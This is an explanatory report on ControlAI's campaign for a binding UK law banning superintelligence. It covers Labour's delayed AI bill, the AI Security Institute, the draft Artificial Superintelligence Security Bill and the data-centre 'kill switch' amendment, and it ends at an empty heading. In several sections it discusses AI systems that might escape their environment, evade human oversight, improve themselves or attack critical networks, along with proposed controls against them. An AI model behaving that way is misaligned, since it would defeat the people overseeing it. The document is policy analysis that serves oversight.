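# ControlAI's campaign for a binding UK law on frontier AI

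## The law Labour promised and how it was delayed

ControlAI is a London-based non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Since late 2024 it has campaigned in Westminster for a binding law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. British oversight of the handful of companies that build these models has so far rested on voluntary commitments, which the companies could drop. A binding law would set legal duties and penalties for breaching them.

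The Labour Party had already promised the kind of law ControlAI is campaigning for, a binding law on frontier AI, in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election. Labour won, and within two weeks the new government included a weaker version of the promise in the King's Speech. By December 2026, under a second Labour prime minister, the government still had no bill before Parliament.

### What Labour promised

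Labour made the pledge in part of one sentence in *Kickstart economic growth*, the economic chapter of its manifesto. The sentence promises "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. It follows a plan for a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators speed up approvals and, a little earlier, promises to support the AI industry and remove planning obstacles to data centres. Labour's decision to include AI safety in its growth policy may help explain why it put growth first when the two conflicted.

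The wording limited the law to a few developers, not the thousands of firms that use their models, but didn't specify what those developers would have to do. In February 2024, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said Labour would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, later quoted a similar remark against him, that Labour would "legislate to require the Frontier AI labs to release their safety data".

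The government writes a King's Speech to open each session of Parliament and list the laws it plans. On 17 July 2024 the King said that his ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those working to ...". This was much softer than the manifesto. In the same paragraph, he said that ministers "will legislate" for new rights at work. The published text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names the Employment Rights Bill in square brackets after that promise, but names no bill after the sentence on AI.

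The briefing notes, which the Prime Minister's Office published on the same day as *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), don't include an AI bill either. Their contents page lists 40 bills and draft bills, including one on cyber security and one on digital information. In his introduction, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote only that the government would harness AI "as we look to strengthen safety frameworks". The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024), found it odd that the speech mentioned AI legislation but the notes did not. Reuters reported in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* that the government had stopped short of proposing any specific law.

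According to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer, what's next for AI in the UK*, Starmer had been about to announce an AI bill in the speech but pulled it at the last minute without disclosing why. If so, the first delay came before the government had formally promised anything.

### What the first bill would have done

The government published no draft of its first bill, so the contents are known only from press reports. These agree that companies would have had to give their models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, for testing. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* describes the aim as vetting new models for misuse and for risks to humanity, and City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reports the same requirement for large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. This requirement goes further than the sharing of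 test data that Kyle had described in opposition, because it would have let the state run its own tests on the models.

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A year later, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI had growing implications for national security and ministers wanted the institute to keep these in mind (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He added that the decision preceded him and that he knew the reasons second-hand. The institute tests whether frontier models could help hackers or people making biological and chemical weapons, and whether people could lose control of the models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that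 AISI "is not a regulator". It has no power to demand a model, so its work depends on the companies' cooperation.

That cooperation dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for testing before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. In a statement carried by WiredGov, the committee called on the next government to name those developers. Publicity was about the strongest sanction available, since withholding a model broke no law.

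Access has improved since, though MPs still disagree about how useful it is. At a hearing in July 2026, the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it had only interim results from a shortened testing period for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this, telling the Business and Trade Committee in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the institute had evaluated all the core recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two accounts could both be true, because a company can grant access but leave testers very little time, and under a voluntary arrangement they cannot insist on more. A law could set the length of the test and require the company to submit the finished model.

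Even so, a duty to submit a model would not have stopped a company from releasing one that tested badly. In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee treats the lack of a power to halt deployment and the lack of a power to obtain models as separate gaps. As reported, the first bill would only have made an existing practice mandatory.

### The delays

The first target date, the end of 2024, passed without a bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing anonymous Labour sources, that ministers would not publish one before the summer. The reason was Donald Trump's return to the White House the month before. According to City AM, ministers were now reluctant to do anything that might discourage investment in AI, especially by American companies. Computing wrote that fear of a backlash from the new administration had repeatedly delayed the bill. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK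 AI Safety Bill* included criticism from Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, and also covered a speech in Paris that February in which the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation".

The evidence for this motive is thinner than the number of articles suggests. TechRepublic and the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), both took the claim from the Guardian, which cited unnamed sources. The motive does fit the timing, and Lewis Silkin was already writing that the bill might come in summer 2025 "if at all".

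The bill did not come in the summer. In June 2025 Kyle decided to replace it with a comprehensive bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, again following the Guardian, reported a delay of at least a year, with nothing ready before a King's Speech that might fall in May 2026. According to Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*, copyright was added because artists and the creative industries had protested. They objected to AI companies using books, music and pictures to train models without the owners' consent.

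This was probably the more damaging of the two postponements. The narrow bill would have affected a few companies, several of which already let AISI test their models. A bill on copyright would set the creative sector against the technology sector, and the testing duty now had to wait until ministers settled that unrelated dispute.

A month later the government was already describing its policy differently. Asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the junior minister Feryal Clark replied on 18 July 2025 that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The manifesto had proposed regulating AI at the point of development. Clark's wording left room for an exception for the most powerful models, but she did not promise one.

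In September 2025 Liz Kendall replaced Kyle at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy, and Narayan joined her as AI minister. Days before he left, Kyle had given a speech on how AI could cut red tape, with £2.7 million for regulators to try out AI systems. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* listed binding regulation among the promises he had not kept.

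Kendall made a smaller promise. She told the Commons science committee that she would legislate to fill any gaps in AI regulation, according to Onwurah, who recalled this when she questioned Narayan in February 2026. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had not seen any completed analysis of those gaps. He could identify one, in online safety law, which did not cover certain chatbots, and ministers were taking powers to close it. He said he had seen no reason to change AISI's design but would keep the matter under review. Labour had moved from pledging to regulate the companies that build frontier models to being willing to fill gaps in the laws on how people use them.

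Kyle's comprehensive bill was supposed to be ready for the King's Speech of May 2026, but the speech contained no AI bill. When the House of Lords debated AI regulation on 4 June, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, describing the government as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). Work on the core of the original bill, compulsory pre-release testing, lapsed late in Starmer's government. On 8 July, with a new prime minister about to take over, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that he was "not at all ruling out" putting the testing on a statutory footing at some point.

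Andy Burnham took office later that month and abolished DSIT in his first week. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gave the official reason that technology underlies all industry and public services and is not a sector of its own. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The business department took frontier and emerging technologies, and the culture department took online safety. Narayan gained the right to attend Cabinet, but not as a full member. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) doubted that the minister nominally in charge of AI would oversee much of this day to day, and quoted a consultant who expected to get no work done with the government before September or October.

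The move both helped and hindered a frontier AI bill. AISI now sat close to the prime minister, but the department that would have drafted the bill no longer existed, and its successors had to agree among themselves. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), they had still not agreed in October, and the government was struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

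### ControlAI and the routes to a law

ControlAI began systematically briefing parliamentarians in November 2024, when the government's own bill was supposedly weeks away. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, a London company that researches AI safety, founded the organisation in 2023 and is its chief executive. Its early campaigns opposed exempting the largest models from the European Union's AI Act and called for a ban on deepfakes. ControlAI is funded by donations, and its backers include Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn is also an investor in Anthropic, one of the few companies that a British law on frontier AI would bind. His investment appears to conflict with the campaign he supports, because a prohibition on superintelligence would limit what Anthropic may build.

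An organisation in this position has three ways to get a law. The surest is a government bill, which normally passes because ministers control most of the time in the House of Commons and usually command a majority there. But ministers must first want to legislate, and they decide what goes in the bill.

The next option is to amend a bill already going through Parliament. Any MP or peer can propose a new clause within the bill's subject, and the government then has to accept it, defeat it or offer an alternative. In 2026, ControlAI advised on an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

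The last is a private member's bill, which is introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has introduced one on AI regulation. Such bills get little debating time, and few become law without government support, but a minister has to respond publicly to a specific proposal. Backbenchers have no department of lawyers to draft their bills, so it helps if a campaign that hopes to use this route brings a draft.

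## Deciding what the law should forbid: from "A Narrow Path" to a draft bill

Lawmakers have three main options for regulating frontier AI: require companies to submit powerful models for testing, require a licence before anyone builds one, or prohibit a kind of system outright. ControlAI has proposed some form of prohibition since 2023. For a time it made licensing the core of its British proposal, but its 2026 draft bill contains no licences.

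Mandatory testing burdens companies less than licensing or prohibition, and Labour's first planned bill would have required it. That bill would also have turned AISI into an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which drew on media reports. The state would have learned what a model could do only after the company had built it. Under licensing, a company must satisfy a regulator before it starts building, so the regulator needs a safety standard to apply. Under a prohibition, no regulator has to judge whether a forbidden system is safe, but lawmakers must define that system precisely enough for a court before anyone has built one.

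The choice also affects AISI's role. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a supporter of ControlAI's campaign proposed making AISI the regulator of the most powerful systems and leaving specialised, tool-like AI alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* attributes AISI's influence so far to its cooperative approach, and leaves open whether a separate regulator should enforce the rules. Companies that now give AISI access to their models might well share less with a body that could prosecute them.

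In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former defence secretary Des Browne argues that AISI's voluntary evaluations could not defend the country if someone built a superintelligent system. Making the evaluations compulsory would not be enough, because testing a model doesn't stop anyone from building it.

### From a compute cap to a licence

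Before the Bletchley summit, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) made three proposals. An international consortium called MAGIC would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence. Everyone else would have to stay under a global cap on the compute used to train a model, initially 10²⁴ floating point operations (FLOP, single calculations), which Miotti and Wasil put at around the size of ChatGPT. Companies below the cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would first have to prove that their model's risks were acceptably low. Miotti and Wasil concede that experts did not know how to prove this, so until they did, this requirement would have worked much like a second, lower cap.

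A year later, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) developed these ideas into a three-phase plan. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately adopt laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, "Stability", they would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undoing those laws. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would learn to measure intelligence and to build AI that is safe by design, as the basis for powerful AI under human control.

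Phase 0 would prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems, breaking out of their environment or surpassing human intelligence at general tasks. It would also prohibit anyone from building a system whose behaviour they cannot bound in advance. Developers of the largest models would need a licence. National regulators, independent of politicians, could halt a training run, revoke a licence, prosecute individuals or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company. Phase 1 includes GUARD, an international research project with much the same role as MAGIC.

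The ban on AI improving AI soon met objections. One reader, commenting on *A Narrow Path* online, thought it addressed few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The reply was that the ban applied only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation, and not to code written by people. A reader pointed out that ChatGPT is also a found system, because training finds its weights by optimisation. The exception for human-written code protects ordinary software, but the ban still covers nearly all of today's useful AI.

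Another commenter thought the plan's main weakness was its reliance on monitoring data centres, which does little to stop algorithms from improving. A third doubted that companies would promptly use a kill switch that cost them money, and suggested giving the regulator control of it. Aguirre (2025) endorsed the plan in *Keep the Future Human*, but found it more centralised and more reliant on prohibition than his own, and thought it would need more political will. China may be a particular problem because regulators independent of politicians fit poorly into a one-party state, and China would have one less reason to comply if it no longer needed foreign chips.

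By April 2025 ControlAI had turned Phase 0 into a short brief for British politicians, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It proposes making AISI an independent regulator that would issue three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Firms building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. A data centre at the compute threshold would take 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to train a model at the training threshold, so the compute licence would cover many sites that could not realistically build a frontier model alone.

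The training threshold was ten times higher than the 2023 cap, and a company could now cross it with permission. The four prohibitions remained and applied to models of any size. In an edition for other countries, also titled *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI added that regulators could delete an offender's AI systems and pursue the offender criminally. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers at an event in Parliament were still calling for licensing in September 2026, the day before MPs received a bill to ban superintelligence.

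### How the draft bill defines superintelligence

ControlAI wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and had the full text online by May 2026. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system by the harm it could do, not by its intelligence or the compute used to train it. To meet the definition, a system must be able to seriously damage UK security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

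Other proposals for a ban, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *The Closing Window* (2026), limit training compute and restrict research that would make those limits less effective. An inspector can check a compute limit during training, but a fixed number goes out of date as developers get more from the same compute, or improve a model after training by letting it work longer on each problem. ControlAI's definition avoids this problem, but a developer cannot know beforehand whether a model will meet it, and a jury would have to decide what a system could do to the army.

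The draft bill's definition also doesn't require autonomy. A model that acted only on instructions, but let a criminal gang get past the intelligence services, might therefore count as superintelligent. By contrast, a 2026 amendment that ControlAI worked on, reproduced in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

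### Precursors

Since a ban on finished superintelligence could come too late, the draft also covers three kinds of precursor.

| Precursor | What the draft names | Main rule | Penalty for breaking that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Designated providers record and report who uses it | Civil penalty, with no amount fixed |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving it | Fine, at a level the minister sets |
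| Accelerant | Automated AI research | Nobody may intentionally pursue it | Up to life imprisonment, or a fine based on turnover for companies |

The Home Secretary would be the responsible minister and could delegate enforcement to a public authority such as AISI. The Home Secretary would also designate compute providers, starting with those that have a significant share of national supply. Each designated provider would have to record its customers, how much compute they received and, as far as it knew, what they used it for. It would also have to report its total capacity and its largest customers' shares. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its compute for an offence. The draft sets no limit on how much compute a customer may buy.

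The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions for the listed skills, publish the reasoning behind them, and review that reasoning at least every six months. Developers would have to filter their training data and make sure training did not reward the listed skills. They would also have to manage other abilities that could carry over into those skills. This last duty could be the most expensive, because a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in software is likely to be good at exploiting them, and programming is one of the main things companies sell AI for.

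### Offences and penalties

A person would commit the main offence either by intentionally doing things designed to develop a superintelligent system or facilitate its development, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of either. Recklessness would require a substantial risk that the person ignored, or accepted when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The court would presume a substantial risk if the person's work had led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. Breaching the prescribed precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness, provided the breach was connected to the risk. A developer accused of acting intentionally could not defend itself by pointing to the benefits it hoped for or to a voluntary safety code.

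The draft defines "facilitate" to include any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. An engineer who deliberately made a model much better at hacking autonomously would therefore commit the main offence, even if the model was far from able to defeat the state. Prosecutors would need the milder offence of neglecting precautions only if they could not prove intent or recklessness.

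The maximum sentence for an individual under ControlAI's draft is life imprisonment. The comparable American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has a maximum of 20 years, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. ControlAI's draft treats employees who take part in a company's offence as having committed it themselves. To escape liability, they must show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would consider seniority when sentencing.

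A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage would apply above a turnover of £180 million, so a firm with a turnover of £2 billion would risk a fine of £200 million. The court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the offence continued, or about £274,000 a day for the same firm. It would also have to confiscate the relevant model weights, data, code and hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction. Losing its model could cost a frontier developer more than the fine.

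### What the draft would catch in practice

Suppose a company's new model can break into a simulated business network without help, which its previous model never managed. This ability would look like what the draft calls cybersecurity attack capability, the ability to gain unauthorised access to networks independently. An expert would probably call the change a material improvement, even if nobody was defending the simulated network.

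If the company had trained the model in Britain to make it better at hacking, it would have committed the main offence. If it had only wanted to improve the model's programming, the case would depend on whether the company had been reckless, and the presumption of substantial risk would count against it. The test would not show that the model met the draft's definition of superintelligence, because an undefended business network is a much easier target than the intelligence services.

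AISI might itself commit an offence by testing a model that did meet the definition. The draft binds the Crown, and therefore government bodies, and makes it an offence to intentionally operate a superintelligent system. Inspectors could demand access to a system and run it for testing, but no clause expressly exempts them from the ban on operating it.

The ban on automated AI research would affect work that the labs already do, including work on safety. A lab might, for example, use AI agents to look for ways to make small models less deceptive. The draft would forbid this if the agents had "material autonomy", meaning that they influenced the goals or methods of the research and no person had specified or approved these before each material stage. A programmer could still use an AI assistant, and a lab could let agents run experiments that a researcher had approved. But the lab could not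 build agents to choose their own methods and carry on from one stage to the next without approval, even to make AI safer.

A lab might get around this by having someone approve every plan without reading it. The draft's definition of the precursor skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Its definition of automated research has no such wording, though it is needed more there because agents can produce plans much faster than people can check them.

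### Models trained abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the draft would not apply to a model they developed wholly outside the UK. An offence requires that a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps take place in the UK. The draft could still cover Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, if its researchers there designed a model but trained it on computers in the United States. A foreign executive who directed work in the UK would also be liable. It is less clear whether the draft would apply if a company ran a superintelligent system on foreign servers for British customers.

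The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction to whoever develops or operates a model that falls short of superintelligence, once a precursor skill posed a material risk to national security. The direction could stop an activity for up to six months and could be renewed, even if nobody had broken the law. It might keep a dangerous foreign model off British servers, but the model would still exist.

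The rest would have to come from a treaty. The draft obliges the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition with verification, inspection and enforcement, and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting every six months. The government would report to Parliament on its progress each year. It would also have to plan for the appearance of superintelligence at home or abroad, and rehearse that plan every six months. The duty is only to seek an agreement, so a government that tried and failed would have complied. ControlAI's draft leaves the details of the treaty to the negotiators, but *The Closing Window* describes how one might work, with large clusters of AI chips moved into monitored data centres and new chips tracked from the factory.

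### Which text, and its errors

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for a "surgical AI Bill" and says that ControlAI gave No. 10 a full draft, prepared with parliamentary lawyers. That could be this draft, an earlier version or a different bill. Parliamentary lawyers worked on this draft too, but that isn't enough to show that the two are the same. "Surgical" would fairly describe a ban on systems that can defeat the state, but it fits the clauses on skills and automated research much less well.

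The link to the bill now before Parliament is firmer. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) confirms that ControlAI drafted the bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that its title in Parliament is the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, without "Security". The definition quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* differs from the May draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The substance probably changed little, though ControlAI may have corrected some of the May draft's mistakes.

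Several of the draft bill's cross-references are wrong. Section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection is about the minister's reviews. The offence of neglecting precautions is in section 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty. Section 18 refers to section 14(1), although section 14 has no subsections, and section 34 cites section 36 for a definition that is in section 35. Lawyers could fix these errors quickly, and a court might overlook some of them.

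Two other drafting errors would matter more. New accelerants should need a vote in Parliament, as new precursor skills do, but section 6(5) applies that requirement to regulations made under section 6(5) itself instead of section 6(4). Read literally, the bill would let ministers add to a list of crimes punishable by life imprisonment through regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects. Section 24 gives whistleblowers immunity from prosecution only "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement. The offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3, so an engineer who reported a project they had worked on could still be prosecuted for it.

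## Winning support in Parliament: briefings, signatures, amendments and a backbench bill

ControlAI needed MPs and peers to take up its proposals. It started in late 2024 with "0 parliamentary contacts", according to lgonza, who co-wrote an assessment of the campaign for the Effective Altruism Forum.

*The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out ControlAI's two-step method. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and its precursors. They then inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and ask each to take a position. In the UK, ControlAI's staff wrote to parliamentarians who had never heard of them, offered a briefing on the risk of extinction, and asked those they had briefed to sign a statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak out publicly and to act in Parliament.

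Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, signed the statement, and in December 2025 he wrote in LabourList that "competing priorities" had held up the promised law. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment that ControlAI had helped to write, and in September he introduced its bill.

The statement is much milder than the bill. It cites warnings of extinction from scientists and the heads of AI companies, praises specialised AI, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signatories ask the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not mention a ban. Someone who wanted only the compulsory testing that Labour had planned in 2024 could sign it, and a Labour MP who did so was asking for nothing beyond the party's manifesto. This made signatures easier to collect,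 but it also makes them weak evidence of support for a prohibition.

Supporters have sometimes blurred the difference. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith said that "numerous UK parliamentarians", many of them in the room, had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. He may have been thinking of a separate international statement that does call for one, but anyone who knew only ControlAI's list could easily have thought he meant its signatories.

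### Counting the signatures

In under three months, more than 20 parliamentarians backed the campaign, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed. The total passed 100 in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which would not vote on a Westminster bill.

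About three policy advisers did this work in the UK, holding more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI, about 48.5% signed. That would account for roughly 80 of the 125 signatures if each meeting was with one new person. The rest presumably came from people who signed by email or had already decided to sign before the meeting, whom lgonza leaves out of the conversion rate.

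Briefings won signatures at a far higher rate than emails from the public. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails through its website, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings. The emails may also have helped in ways that are harder to count, such as by making MPs more willing to accept a briefing.

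ControlAI's recruitment has slowed, from about 100 supporters in its first year to about 25 in the next five months. The most sympathetic politicians probably signed first, and the organisation was also turning to other work. Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026), described 2026 as the year to turn British support into "concrete policy change", while ControlAI expanded in the United States, Canada and Germany.

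### How the campaign compares with others

The assessment that lgonza co-wrote compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and calls it one of the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent political history. Three of the eight also collected the names of national politicians over a clear period. Zero Hour seeks support for a Climate and Nature Bill, the People's Pledge sought a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask sought the law that became the Climate Change Act 2008. Readers can calculate monthly rates from the assessment's totals.

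| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Signatories per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI comes second on the total, but that figure includes peers and devolved politicians, while the People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs. On MPs alone, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The claim about resources also depends on which campaign ControlAI is compared with. ControlAI had far fewer people working on Parliament than the Big Ask, which had 10 to 20. But Zero Hour had only one or two, although it could also draw on volunteers.

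Even the figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because the campaigns asked MPs for different things. Supporters of the Big Ask signed an early day motion, which formally records MPs' opinion but commits them to very little. Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a high commitment, which seems too high because the statement repeats a promise by the governing party. The campaigns' lengths also affect the comparison, because a campaign that has run for more than five years has had time to use up its easiest signatures.

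Other differences favour ControlAI. Climate change was a familiar issue by 2005, and Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. When ControlAI began, very few politicians anywhere had taken a public position on extinction from AI, so persuading 46 or so MPs was harder than persuading the same number to back an established cause.

The assessment is not independent. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft, and the assessment recommends giving it more money. The assessment discloses all this, and its figures are detailed enough for readers to reach a less flattering conclusion.

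The Big Ask is a useful guide to how much support a government might notice. It won the support of 64% of MPs and got about 200,000 people to write to them, and a climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the campaign's launch. After 16 months, ControlAI had the support of about 7% of MPs. Signatures can also lapse quickly; the Conservative Environment Network's caucus fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election. ControlAI's list includes members of all the main Westminster parties and many peers, who do not face elections, so a bad result for one party would do less damage.

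### The debates in the House of Lords

The first visible results came in the Lords, where any member can seek a short debate by putting a question to the government. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked how ministers would keep advanced AI controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech and called on the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it.

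Nine of the 12 speakers, not counting the minister, appear on ControlAI's list of supporters, though some may have signed later. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer who is not on the list, began with "some scepticism". She cited experts who think language models will never reach human-level intelligence without something closer to a body, and spent most of her speech on power cuts and unreliable data.

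Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that most AI should be regulated where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave the developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought one AI bill covering everything would be very difficult. He gave no reason why the narrower rules in Labour's manifesto would be difficult.

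Three weeks later, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. This time only four of the ten speakers other than the minister were on ControlAI's list. The debate was much less one-sided, with five speakers supporting a moratorium or prohibition and five expressing doubts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

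Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not agree to one under President Trump. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, called it unenforceable after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. Lord Markham, a Conservative, said nuclear weapons had spread even though they need large, visible facilities. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide, and feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build it first.

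Markham's argument is strong against a ban that only Britain adopts, but weaker against an international one if training superintelligence would take large data centres. Goldsmith had argued on 8 January that the most advanced systems depend on chips made with scarce machinery and installed in massive data centres, which gives governments something to monitor.

Three of the five doubters still wanted new rules. Neville-Jones wanted to require companies to report what they were doing with AI, and Lord Patel favoured measured regulation alongside other countries. Tarassenko asked for a consultation on making companies submit their models to AISI, which is close to Labour's abandoned plan. This suggests that a testing law could attract peers who would vote against ControlAI's bill.

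The minister, Baroness Lloyd, offered little to either group. She said that AISI had tested more than 30 models in close collaboration with the labs, and that she could not speculate about legislation. She did not say whether the government would seek a moratorium. A short debate puts a minister's position on record and takes only one determined peer to arrange, but it ends without a vote, and the minister can answer a question about building AI by talking about how it is used.

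### The "kill switch" amendment

An amendment to a government bill is harder to dismiss than a question in a debate. On 18 March 2026 Sobel proposed a new clause, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026). It would have allowed regulations letting a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency.

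The minister could use the power only with reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation.

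These safeguards made the clause easier to support than a ban, and Sobel found 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Eight of them are on ControlAI's list and, with Sobel, make up about a fifth of the MPs who had signed the campaign statement by May. The kill switch was also easy to explain, and Computer Weekly and The Telegraph both covered it.

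The clause would have applied only to AI systems already available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. If an unreleased model escaped its developer's control and attacked the power grid, the minister might have had no power to act, even though this is close to the scenario that most worries ControlAI. The clause also would not have required ministers to make the regulations.

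ControlAI said that the clause could put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The wording it meant appears only in a list of subjects on which ministers would have had to report every six months, so it would not have restricted the development of superintelligence.

The Commons considered the bill on 16 June, and Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows Sobel's clause in the main group of amendments for debate. MPs never voted on it. They rejected all three proposals they did vote on, the closest by 246 to 162, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then passed without Sobel's clause. MPs would almost certainly have rejected the clause too, but a vote would have shown how many were prepared to oppose the government on AI.

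### Sobel's bill and the September letter

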